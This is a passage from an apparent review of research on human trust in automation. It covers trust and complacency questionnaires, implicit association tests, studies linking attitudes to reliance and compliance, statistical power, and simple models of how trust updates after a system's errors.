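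Merritt and colleagues tested the scales against something resembling behaviour. They asked respondents to imagine that they were very busy and to rate, from "never" to "constantly", how often they would monitor automation in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. Of the complacency scales, only the monitoring subscale predicted the answers. The correlation was −0.38; the figure of −0.42 that the paper's abstract reports as a correlation is a regression coefficient.

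A high score on the monitoring subscale means reluctance to monitor. The outcome, which Merritt and colleagues call "hypothetical complacency", is scored so that a high value means frequent monitoring, despite its name. The negative relationship between the two is therefore in the expected direction, with people who saw little need to watch automation also expecting to watch it less. The paper describes opposite directions in different places, but only this one fits the wording of the questions.

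The old complacency scale explained about 1% of the differences in expected monitoring, and adding the two new subscales raised this to 14%. All the older questionnaires together explained 6%, and adding the subscales raised this to 16%. People with high expectations of automation expected to monitor less (a correlation of −0.25), as did people with a high propensity to trust machines, though the correlation was weaker (−0.15).

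This supports the monitoring subscale less than it appears to. Asking people whether they are likely to watch for errors when busy is almost the same as asking how often they would monitor an autopilot when busy. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, so anyone trying to be consistent would produce a correlation. Nobody in the study had any automation to monitor, and most respondents knew automation from things like car navigation. Merritt and colleagues suggest eye tracking as a better test, since it records where people look rather than where they expect to look.

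### Matching the attitude to the act

Another reason for the monitoring subscale to do better than the others is that it is about monitoring. Ajzen and Fishbein, whose chain from beliefs to behaviour Lee and See adopted, argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act best when both are equally specific. An attitude question should predict an act better when it shares more of the act's target, context and time.

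The standard demonstration that specific attitudes predict behavior better than general ones comes from research on birth control. In a 1979 study, Davidson and Jaccard asked women about their attitudes and then recorded whether they used birth control pills over the next two years. Use of the pills correlated at only 0.08 with attitude toward birth control in general, 0.32 with attitude toward birth control pills, 0.53 with attitude toward using the pills, and 0.57 with attitude toward using them during the next two years.

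A general attitude toward automation predicts a single act poorly because it combines opinions about many things, most of them irrelevant to that act. An operator who agrees that she trusts machines may be thinking of cash machines, autopilots and her telephone, but whether she opens a planner's proposal in the middle of a search depends on that planner and on what else she is doing. By the same argument, a general attitude should better predict a general pattern of behaviour, such as how much she uses automation of all kinds over several years.

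Jessup and colleagues applied this principle to propensity to trust. They took a questionnaire of six statements about technology, such as "Generally, I trust technology", and replaced the word "technology" with "automated agent". Fifty-five people filled in the original questionnaire, the adapted one and the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Each then played a betting game in a team with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The researchers used the bets to measure trusting behaviour and also asked participants how trustworthy the robot seemed.

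The adapted questionnaire was more reliable than the original, and it was the only one of the three that significantly predicted both the robot's perceived trustworthiness and the bets. One would expect this result from the principle, and changing one term is an easy way to improve a questionnaire.

But the experiment had only 55 participants. At that size, a correlation of 0.27 is statistically significant and one of 0.26 is not, so one questionnaire can reach significance and another miss it even though they predict almost equally well. Showing that the new wording predicts better requires testing the difference between the two correlations, which takes many more people. Also, although "automated agent" is closer to a robot than "technology" is, the statements still did not mention betting, the act they were meant to predict.

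Scholz and colleagues found mixed results with a much larger sample. Their participants imagined having £10 and deciding how much to send to a stranger or to an unfamiliar robot, who would receive three times the amount and could return some of it. Trust in technology and trust in people both predicted the money sent to the robot, with no significant difference between them, although by the principle trust in technology should have predicted it better. The participants did not see a robot or play for real money, so they may have treated the two partners similarly.

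More specific questions can also be less useful for studying prior attitudes. Asking an operator "Do you intend to approve this planner's next schedule?" might best predict whether she will approve it, but would be of little use for finding out whether an opinion she already held affected her decision. Scholz and colleagues likewise warn that a scale for one narrow kind of machine can be hard to interpret theoretically. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the class of software, such as automated planners, before the person encounters the one in the experiment.

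### Trust in one particular system

The most widely used trust questionnaire measures state trust rather than a prior attitude, because people can answer it only with a particular system in mind, and their answers should change if that system starts to fail. It is a checklist of 12 statements about "the system", including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, and researchers often reverse the ratings for these and average all 12.

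The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry lists 19 statements from a questionnaire by Körber, including "I trust the system," which is about state trust, and "Automated systems generally work well," which is about propensity. An average of all 19 would therefore mix the attitudes a person brought to the experiment with what they learned during it.

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) sought to base the checklist on data about word meanings rather than on a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them assemble 96 words connected with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people judged the similarity of every pair among the 30 most relevant words (435 pairs). The researchers grouped similar words and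 wrote statements based on the groups. For example, "cruel" and "harm" led to a statement that the system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, gave the work by Jian and colleagues 46%, or six of the 13 points on their checklist of good practice. They object that Jian and colleagues never defined trust, did not explain how they turned words into statements, and may never have tested the statements themselves. The published work contained no test of reliability or validity. The reviewers also noted that the groups of words behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines.

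Answers also tend to be too positive. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) found that the original checklist skewed toward positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

Two validations in 2025 filled some of these gaps for AI. The CSIRO study began with two experiments of 270 people each, who read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant, or an app for medical diagnosis or booking flights. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system performed well than when it performed badly, and differences in the system's integrity had similarly large effects. Statistical models that included trust scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. In the experiment on performance, no other predictor remained significant once trust was included. But these were intentions about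 imaginary systems, and the researchers said a test against actual behaviour would be valuable.

The CSIRO researchers then reduced the checklist to three statements: that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that the assistant is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it. In two further experiments with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished good from bad systems and predicted intentions about as well as the full one. It is also quick enough that an experimenter could use it after every few prompts to track changes in an operator's trust, whereas 12 questions would interrupt the mission. However, because all three statements are positive, the short form does not correct for people who agree with everything, and it gives no separate score for distrust.

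It may be worth scoring distrust separately from trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, but still missed one of the researchers' own standards. They recommend always reporting both scores. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), at the US Army Research Laboratory, also used a two-part version of the checklist to reanalyse data on trust in machines.

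Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the ratings correlated at about −0.95. But that correlation was across words, and different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so it shows only that words close to trust in meaning, such as "honesty", are far from distrust. One person might still both trust and distrust the same system. The coastal operator, for example, might trust the planner's fuel calculations but be wary of its search routes, and so agree with statements of both kinds.

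The case for scoring trust and distrust separately is not settled, because every trust statement on the checklist is positive and nearly every distrust statement is an accusation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two groups of statements, but notes that the wording could have produced them and still accepts a single total. Scharowski and colleagues' averages are consistent with an effect of wording, since distrust in all four videos was about one point lower than the exact reverse of the trust score. People may hesitate to call a car "underhanded" even when it drives badly.

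### The implicit association test

All these questionnaires depend on what people are able and willing to report about themselves. A soldier might not admit to disliking equipment that the army has just bought, and someone who sincerely reports no opinion of automation might still react to it with unease. Researchers have therefore tried to measure implicit attitudes, which are evaluations inferred from responses made under time pressure rather than from what people say. The best-known method is the implicit association test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Merritt and colleagues have since used implicit attitudes to study trust in an automated system.

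The participant sorts words into categories as fast as possible by pressing a left or a right key. A version for automation could go as follows:

1. The participant practises sorting words for machines, such as "autopilot", to the left and words for people, such as "pilot", to the right.
2. The participant practises sorting pleasant words to the left and unpleasant ones to the right.
3. The two tasks are combined, so that the left key serves for both machines and pleasant words, and the right key for both people and unpleasant words.
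4. Machines and people swap sides, and the participant practises the new arrangement.
5. In a second combined task, people share a key with pleasant words, and machines share one with unpleasant words.

Half of the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. Sorting should be easier when a person already associates the two categories that share a key. Someone who associates machines with pleasant things should therefore be faster in step 3 than in step 5.

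The usual score, called *D*, is the difference between the average response times in the two combined tasks, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times in both. If a participant averages 700 milliseconds when machines share a key with pleasant words and 820 when they share one with unpleasant words, and the standard deviation is 300, *D* is 120 / 300, or 0.4 in favour of machines. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting extreme scores just because they respond slowly or erratically.

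The main objection to this test of implicit attitudes is that the same person often gets quite different scores on different days. The test is fairly consistent within one session, with a reliability of about 0.8, but the correlation between sessions is typically only about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a third of the people who score above the median the first time will score below it the second time. A researcher who divides operators into those with favourable and unfavourable implicit attitudes would put many of them in the other group if they were tested again a week later.

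Defenders of the test reply that attitudes themselves may vary with mood and recent experience, and that a noisy measure can still reveal differences between large groups. The first reply raises a problem for research on prior attitudes, because an attitude that changes within a week is hardly a disposition that an operator brings to the job. The second reply is correct, but most experiments on supervisory control have only a few dozen participants.

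The meaning of the scores is also unclear. The test compares two categories, so a preference for machines could come from a low opinion of human pilots. People who find it hard to switch between rules may get larger scores whatever their attitude. Someone can also associate robots with unpleasant words because films have often portrayed them as killers, without expecting anything bad from a scheduling program.

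Averaging four sessions would reduce the noise, raising a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8 by the standard formula for combining measurements. All four sessions would have to take place before the operator first used the planner, because her experience with it could affect any later measurement.

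## How well attitudes predict reliance and compliance

A trust questionnaire is useful for selecting or training supervisors only if its scores predict how they later behave. Researchers usually expect a high propensity to trust automation to make people trust a particular planner (state trust), which in turn leads them to approve more of its schedules and leave it running for longer.

Such a chain can be weak even if both of its links are real. If propensity affects behaviour only through state trust, and both relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between propensity and behaviour is the product of the correlations at the two links. Two correlations of 0.5 give 0.25, while correlations of 0.5 and 0.15 give less than 0.08. The size of each link therefore matters as well as its statistical significance.

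### From propensity to trust in one system

Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen's *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008) is among the best-known studies of how propensity becomes trust in a particular machine. In it, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. They rated the same six trust statements at different times, and their answers appeared to measure two different things, a disposition they brought with them and trust based on their history with the aid. Students also disagreed about how good the aid was when its actual characteristics were the same, partly because they differed in personality and propensity. Their perceptions of the aid explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained.

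That large figure is for perceptions of the aid, not prior attitudes. People who have just described a machine as competent and dependable are unlikely to say they distrust it, so the two sets of answers should match closely. Propensity is one influence on those perceptions.

Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) added an implicit association test in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*. Participants took the test, filled in a questionnaire on their propensity to trust, and then screened X-ray images with an aid whose performance was clearly good, clearly poor or ambiguous. The two scores did not significantly correlate. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with a more favourable implicit attitude trusted it more, and a high propensity to trust added to the effect. Merritt and her co-authors concluded that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system.

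The result fits the prediction that dispositions matter most when the evidence is unclear. It also fits the CSIRO finding that propensity predicts trust in systems that perform well but not in those that perform badly, since people have little to interpret when a machine is obviously bad. But both studies concern what people said about a system, so neither shows that a favourable attitude changed how often anyone followed its advice.

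Personal characteristics correlate modestly with trust in automation. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 63 correlations from 16 studies. Characteristics of the person correlated with trust at 0.16 on average, compared with 0.41 for characteristics of the automation, such as its reliability. The personal category includes much besides attitudes, so the correlation for propensity to trust alone could well be higher.

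Personality may also affect how trust changes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports a study in which 130 people did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. A cluster analysis sorted them by how their trust changed into "Bayesian decision makers", "disbelievers" and "oscillators". The groups differed significantly on seven of the 28 characteristics measured in a survey before the task. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences, so some of the seven are probably real, but finding out which would require a new sample.

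### Trust and behaviour at the X-ray screen

Behaviour is harder to study because participants have to be free to reject the automation, and they may reject it more often than the experimenter would like. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Drzakowski (2005) had 253 students act as airport screeners. They had 20 minutes to inspect images of suitcases, 30% of which contained a gun or knife. They gained 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They gained 25 for clearing a harmless bag, lost 25 for searching one, and lost 10 for each minute that passed. Before deciding on any bag, they could run an "Automatic Weapons Detector", which took five seconds to give its recommendation.

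Drzakowski tried to produce high trust in some students and low trust in others. The high-trust group learned that the detector was right 85% of the time, never broke down and always gave the same answer for the same bag. The low-trust group learned that it was right 65% of the time, might give different answers for the same bag and might break down. Drzakowski also varied students' confidence in their own screening by telling them after a practice round that they had been right on either 90% or 45% of the bags.

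Students who trusted the detector more, or felt more warmly toward it, used it more. This is evidence for a link between state trust and behaviour, but the detector performed as described, so students with the better detector had good reason to use it more whether or not trust affected their decision. The 1993 complacency questionnaire, which was meant to measure general attitudes, was not reliable enough in this sample to support firm conclusions.

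In the first sessions, the students used the detector so little that Drzakowski added a version in which it ran automatically on every image. Eighteen students in the thesis never used the detector. About half of the sample did the automatic version. The two halves had similar attitudes beforehand, but those who had to use the detector liked it more by the end (*p* = 0.01). Using a machine can evidently improve attitudes toward it, as well as result from them, so a correlation between use and an attitude measured afterwards is hard to interpret.

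Compulsory use may also have weakened the effect of initial trust on later trust. Trust before the main task correlated with trust after it at 0.52 among students who could avoid the detector and at 0.35 among those who could not. With about 126 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is only suggestive. It could be explained by people who avoid a machine having less opportunity to change their minds about it.

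The thesis and the article by Merritt and Ilgen describe nearly the same number of students doing nearly the same task, and Ilgen worked at the university where the thesis was written. Their data may overlap, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

There is less evidence that attitudes predict reliance when supervisors can also consult a colleague, as they often can. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave X-ray screeners simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the screeners believed was another person. Many participants disregarded both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation more than the human favored the automation's advice more in the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative trust nor relative liking was significantly related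 to reliance.

The timing again fits the theory that initial attitudes matter most at the start. However, the attitude that mattered was liking, which few trust questionnaires measure. The finding also leaves out everyone who ignored both advisers, and an unfavourable attitude toward automation could have been one reason they did so.

### Seventeen Army aviators

The most relevant null result comes from Ranes and colleagues' study of 17 US Army aviators, 16 of them men, who averaged 39 years of age and nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator that required them to simultaneously track a target with a joystick, manage resources, handle communications and monitor the state of a system.

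Automation was available for all four jobs, and a prompt to switch it on appeared when performance fell below a threshold. Ranes and colleagues recorded delegation (unprompted use), compliance (prompted use) and reliance (time switched on). The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in Jessup's adapted propensity questionnaire before the first trial and the 12-statement trust checklist after every trial.

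Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation reported higher state trust (*p* = 0.047). Neither score significantly predicted any of the three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Propensity to trust | State trust | What did predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | *p* = 0.738 | *p* = 0.990 | Type of task |
| Compliance | *p* = 0.716 | *p* = 0.386 | Workload |
| Reliance | *p* above 0.48 | *p* above 0.48 | Delegation and, less strongly, compliance |

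The abstract gives every *p*-value for behaviour as above 0.48, which is true for reliance but not for the relationship between state trust and compliance. This error does not change the conclusion.

Delegation depended strongly on the type of task. Across four trials, the 17 aviators had 68 opportunities to delegate each task. They delegated resource management 59 times, tracking 51 times, communications 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need continuous adjustment, so the benefit of delegating them is obvious. When nearly everyone delegates a task, a questionnaire has little variation to predict.

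Aviators were more likely to comply when they were busy. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Pilots may therefore accept help because they are overloaded, even if they don't particularly trust it.

The null result applies only to reliance measured as the time the automation was switched on. By that measure, an aviator who watched the automation suspiciously for five minutes relied on it as much as one who ignored it for five minutes while it was on. The aviators may have kept watching, because leaving the automation on for longer improved their scores, by about one point for every extra 10% of the time, but did not reduce the workload they reported. Trust might have been related to how closely they watched, but the team has not reported the eye movements it recorded.

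Another difficulty is that the aviators rated their state trust at the end of each trial, after the behaviour it was meant to predict. They also had little chance in five minutes to match their trust to the automation's quality, and they used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough. Given that the aviators' behaviour did not respond to this difference in reliability, it is less surprising that it did not vary with their opinions.

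### What 17 people can and cannot show

Ranes and colleagues describe their result as a gap between belief and behaviour. But with so few participants, they would probably have found no significant relationship even if a moderate one existed. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The calculation below is for a simple correlation between propensity and behaviour.

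1. Convert correlations to a scale on which chance error has nearly the same size everywhere. The formula is *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), and the standard error of *z* is 1 / √(*n* − 3). For 17 people, this is 1 / √14, or 0.267.
2. Find the smallest result that counts as significant. At the usual 5% level, *z* must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.524. Converted back, this is a correlation of 0.48.
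3. Allow for bad luck. If the true correlation were exactly 0.48, about half of all such studies would fall below the threshold. For 80% of them to pass it, the true *z* must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it, at 0.748.
4. Convert this back to a correlation, which gives 0.63.

A study of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.63, but few attitudes predict behaviour that well. If the true correlation were 0.30, the chance of a significant result would be about 21%, and if it were 0.15, about 9%. To have an 80% chance, a study would need about 85 people for a correlation of 0.30 and about 350 for one of 0.15.

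These figures are approximate because the actual analysis used models that accounted for the repeated trials. Repeating the trials measures each aviator's behaviour more reliably, but there are still only 17 propensity scores. Army pilots' opinions of automation may also vary less than the general public's, which would make a relationship even harder to find.

The positive result in the same study is no more certain. The reported statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between propensity and state trust, which is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.78. Only this relationship reached significance, but that is poor evidence that propensity is more closely tied to trust than to behaviour.

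The data are evidence against very strong relationships. If the observed correlation were zero, for example, plausible true values would range from about −0.48 to 0.48. This is discouraging for an air force that hopes to identify heavy users of automation by questionnaire.

### The pooled correlation between trust and dependence

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) combined published correlations between people's self-reported trust in automation and how much they depended on it, which helps compensate for small samples in individual studies. Dependence included compliance, reliance and switching the automation on. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence.

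With a correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, about 55% of people with above-median trust would also show above-median dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Measurement error explains part of why the correlation is so low, but not most of it. If both measures had a reliability of only 0.7, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.21.

The average correlation depends heavily on a few sources. Of the 25 correlations Patton lists, five come from one study by Chien and colleagues. When correlations are weighted by sample size, these five have about half the total weight. The weighted average is 0.16 with that study and 0.10 without it. Several studies also reported separate correlations for different behaviours by the same people, so the 25 correlations provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

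The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from a 1996 study by Muir and Moray with only six participants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation from the same article, also with six participants, is −0.16. Still, the correlations vary too much for chance alone to explain. Their variance is about three times what sampling error would produce if they were independent, which suggests that trust matters more in some situations than in others.

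Part of the variation follows Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. All nine correlations between trust and reliance in Patton's list are positive, with a weighted average of 0.20. Of the ten correlations between trust and compliance, four are negative, and the average without Chien's study is almost exactly zero. One explanation is that an alert attracts attention and gives people something to check, so they can decide on the evidence, whereas leaving a silent system alone requires trusting that its silence means nothing is wrong. However, the comparison is flawed because omitting nonsignificant results makes published averages too high. Patton notes that one study reported its significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for compliance, where the relationship was not significant.

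Trust was more closely related to where people looked. Across the studies that tracked eye movements, people with more trust monitored the automation less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation and comes from very few studies, one of which had six participants. Still, it suggests that a researcher who counts only approvals may miss an effect of attitude. For example, two operators might approve the same schedules even though one only glanced at them and the other inspected them for a minute.

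A later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation across people. It also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast.

The two findings are compatible because making a planner more reliable can lead the same person to trust it more and use it more, even if comparisons between people show almost no relationship between trust and use. People use rating scales differently, so one operator's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. They also differ in skill, caution and obedience, which affect what they do. A designer who improves a planner can therefore expect trust and use to rise together, but a commander cannot tell from two operators' trust ratings which of them will use it more.

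A group of people can report more trust in one source of advice but rely more on another. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 French professionals who screen job applications to assess two fictitious candidates, one clearly better suited to the post. Some received a recommendation from a human expert, some received one from an algorithm, and some received none. The recruiters said they trusted the human expert more, but when the algorithm recommended the worse candidate, they favoured that candidate over the better one.

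Detecting an effect of prior attitudes on behaviour may take a very large study. The correlation between propensity and state trust was 0.49 in the Army study, and the correlation between state trust and dependence was 0.15. If propensity affects dependence only through state trust, the correlation between propensity and dependence would be the product of the two, about 0.07, and detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 1,600 people. The 0.49 estimate is very uncertain, and propensity could affect behaviour in other ways, such as by making people reluctant to open a proposal at all. But the usual experiment, with a few dozen operators, could not reliably detect a correlation anywhere near 0.07.

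### When an attitude has room to matter

Parasuraman and Riley argued in 1997 that the use of automation is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact. In a simple model of the coastal operator's decision, the same difference in trust can strongly affect the decision in one setting and have no effect in another.

Suppose an operator can approve a schedule at once or check it first, and that a check would reveal any fault. If she believes the schedule is sound with probability *p*, a bad schedule wastes *L* minutes and a check takes *c* minutes, she should approve without checking when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *c*. Suppose a check takes one minute, and one operator thinks 95% of schedules are sound while another thinks 90% are. If a bad schedule wastes 5 minutes, both should approve at once, because the expected losses are 15 and 30 seconds. If it wastes 100 minutes, both should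 check. Their difference in trust affects what they do only if a bad schedule wastes between 10 and 20 minutes.

Risk enters this model through *L* and workload through *c*. If the operators are so busy that checking means losing the equivalent of 20 minutes, both should approve at once, even when a bad schedule would waste 100 minutes. An experiment could therefore find no effect of attitude because its stakes were too low or too high, or because everyone was overloaded. In most laboratory tasks, participants lose a few points for a mistake, which is probably too little to make a trusting person hesitate.

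#### Workload

In the model, workload puts pressure on people to accept help, which fits the aviators' greater compliance when busy. Other findings are mixed. Patton found only a few studies that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour. In one, a heavier workload raised both trust and compliance, but reliance was highest under the lighter workload. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance, yet people looked at the automated task less when they were busy. In a third, busy people looked at the automation less even though they also trusted it less. They did so because their attention was on other things, not because they trusted it more.

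Difficulty can also reduce dependence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder problem may lead people to depend on a decision aid even when they could do better without it, but that the aid may also make more mistakes on hard problems. If the mistakes are obvious, trust falls and people may depend on the aid less. Whether a difficult mission increases or reduces reliance depends partly on whether operators can see the planner's errors.

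#### Confidence in one's own ability

If the alternative to using a planner is doing the work oneself, trust in the planner has to be compared with trust in oneself. An operator who rates the planner 5 out of 7 and herself 3 has reason to accept its schedules, while a colleague who also rates it 5 but herself 6 does not. A questionnaire that measured only trust in the planner would give both the same score.

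Lee and Moray developed this idea in the 1990s, in experiments on a simulated plant whose pumps people could run by hand or automatically. The difference between trust and self-confidence was significantly related to the choice of automatic control. But Drzakowski recounts that people sometimes chose manual control even though their trust was greater than their self-confidence, in 25% of early trials and 13% of later ones. Lee and Moray thought these people might have been experimenting to see what would happen.

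The later evidence is mixed. In Drzakowski's thesis, self-confidence did not significantly alter the effect of trust on use of the weapons detector. Patton ran three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships, and people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. In the warehouse experiment, making the task harder neither reduced people's self-confidence nor increased their use of automation. In the first ship experiment, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the second, use depended on how hard people felt they were working.

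Self-confidence does not always match skill. Patton cites research in which people were overconfident, especially on difficult tasks, and a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between people's accuracy without automation and their use of it. A supervisor may therefore reject a planner's schedules because she overestimates her own ability, even if her opinion of automation is ordinary. In one study that Patton reviews, people who first did a task by hand were more confident in their own performance than those who began with automation.

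#### Instructions and the freedom to refuse

An attitude can affect behaviour only if the person has a choice. If everyone follows an order to open each proposal, the log will show no differences for attitude to explain. People often follow instructions less consistently than this. In the MIT experiment, for example, only nine of 31 participants consistently considered the planner's schedules when prompted. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) also reports experiments in which small differences in the description of an automated aid changed how much people depended on it at first.

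The design of the software determines how people can refuse it. When the detector was optional, Drzakowski's students could show their attitude toward it by not using it, and many hardly used it. When it ran on every image, they could show their attitude only by disagreeing with its recommendations. Patton reports a related suggestion by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely connected when people have less freedom to decide, or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them.

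People may also stay with whatever they are already doing. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes a proposal that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. If so, operators take over only when they distrust the automation enough to overcome their reluctance to switch, and the log would not show moderate distrust. An operator could dislike a planner for an entire mission and still be scored as fully reliant on it.

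Some experiments don't let participants ignore the software. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for missions, using software that recommended one option as Plan A and offered a second as Plan B. Each student made 200 choices, with 25 seconds for each. This design clearly measures whether people follow a plan, but it cannot identify operators who would otherwise never look at the proposals.

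For half of these students, the software also labelled each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They accepted Plan A less readily when the label was "somewhat", whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A person's general opinion of automation does not change between missions, so it cannot explain why they accept one plan and reject the next. The total number they accept out of 200 is a fairer test, because their opinion could still affect it.

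## How briefing and experience change a prior attitude

An operator's opinion of a planner can change because of something she reads or hears before using it, and again as she watches it work. Unless experience quickly corrects mistaken opinions, an armed force has reason to worry about what its operators think on the first day, and a good briefing could matter a great deal.

### A simple updating rule

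The simplest account of learning from experience is that people move their trust part of the way toward the performance they have just observed:

new trust = old trust + *a* × (observed performance − old trust)

Trust and performance run from 0 to 1, and *a* is the share of the difference between them that a person makes up with each observation. Trust stays fixed when *a* is 0 and depends only on the planner's latest schedule when *a* is 1.

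Suppose one operator starts with a trust of 0.9 and another with 0.5. The planner performs steadily at 0.7, and *a* is 0.2 for both.

| Observations | Enthusiast's trust | Sceptic's trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

After *n* observations, the gap is the original gap times (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so here it halves about every three observations. If *a* were 0.05, the gap would be 0.24 after ten observations and would reach 0.04 after about 45.

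Rules of this kind date back to at least 1992, when Lee and Moray modelled trust in their simulated plant as a function of the previous level of trust, the plant's output and whether a pump had just failed (recounted in Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*).

The rule is consistent with the theory that dispositions matter most before people have seen a system perform. But the example assumes that both operators see the same performance, weigh successes and failures equally, and look equally often, and all of these assumptions may be false for real operators.

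### What one error does to trust

Most experiments measure trust once, at the end, but Yang and her co-authors had 75 people rate it after each of 40 trials. Participants first studied 150 pictures. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. They rated their trust on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100.

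| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust by about three times as much as good advice raised it. The updating rule produces much of this difference even without the special sensitivity to errors that researchers often infer from it. If a success counts as a performance of 1 and a failure as 0, trust that starts at 0.75 can rise by at most 0.25 after a success but fall by up to 0.75 after a failure, so the fall is three times the rise when *a* is the same for both.

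Final trust in the three groups averaged 57, 74 and 82, so most participants' trust had more room to fall than to rise. At a trust of about 70, the average changes correspond to nearly the same *a*, roughly 0.05 after good advice and 0.06 after bad advice.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with a robot. People who had only read a short document about the robot gave it an average trust score of 65.3. The score rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered some material successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. If 100 is full trust, the rise was 32% of the possible increase from 65.3, and the fall was 25% of the 76.5 score.

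There is still some sign that errors carry extra weight. In Yang's experiment, final trust was below the aid's true accuracy in all three groups, although a rating of 57 does not have to mean "right 57% of the time". If people do weigh failures more heavily than successes, long experience would still bring the enthusiast and the sceptic together, but both would trust the planner too little. Their trust would settle around *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of schedules that are good and *k* is the weight of a failure relative to a success. For a planner that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.70 if *k* is 1 but 0.54 if *k* is 2.

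The same error can have different effects on trust, which is a more serious problem for the rule. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their correct answer. Good advice raised trust more among people who had first answered wrongly than among those who had already been right. Trust therefore depended on what the advice did for the person as well as on its accuracy. By the same logic, the coastal operator would lose less trust over a bad schedule she caught than over an equally bad one she approved.

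Prior attitudes also lasted longer than the rule predicts. At the same level of reliability, participants who scored 10 points higher on propensity to trust at the start reported about 4.5 points more trust after the 40th trial. With an *a* of 0.05 or 0.06, only about a tenth of an initial gap should have remained. Some people may choose high numbers on any scale, which would make their trust look more persistent than it is. But a disposition might also raise or lower trust throughout, not only at the start.

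Prior attitudes also persist when people compare AI with human advisers. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, describes trust in both as falling after a failure and slowly recovering over a series of correct recommendations, but trust in the AI stays lower throughout.

#### All-or-none beliefs

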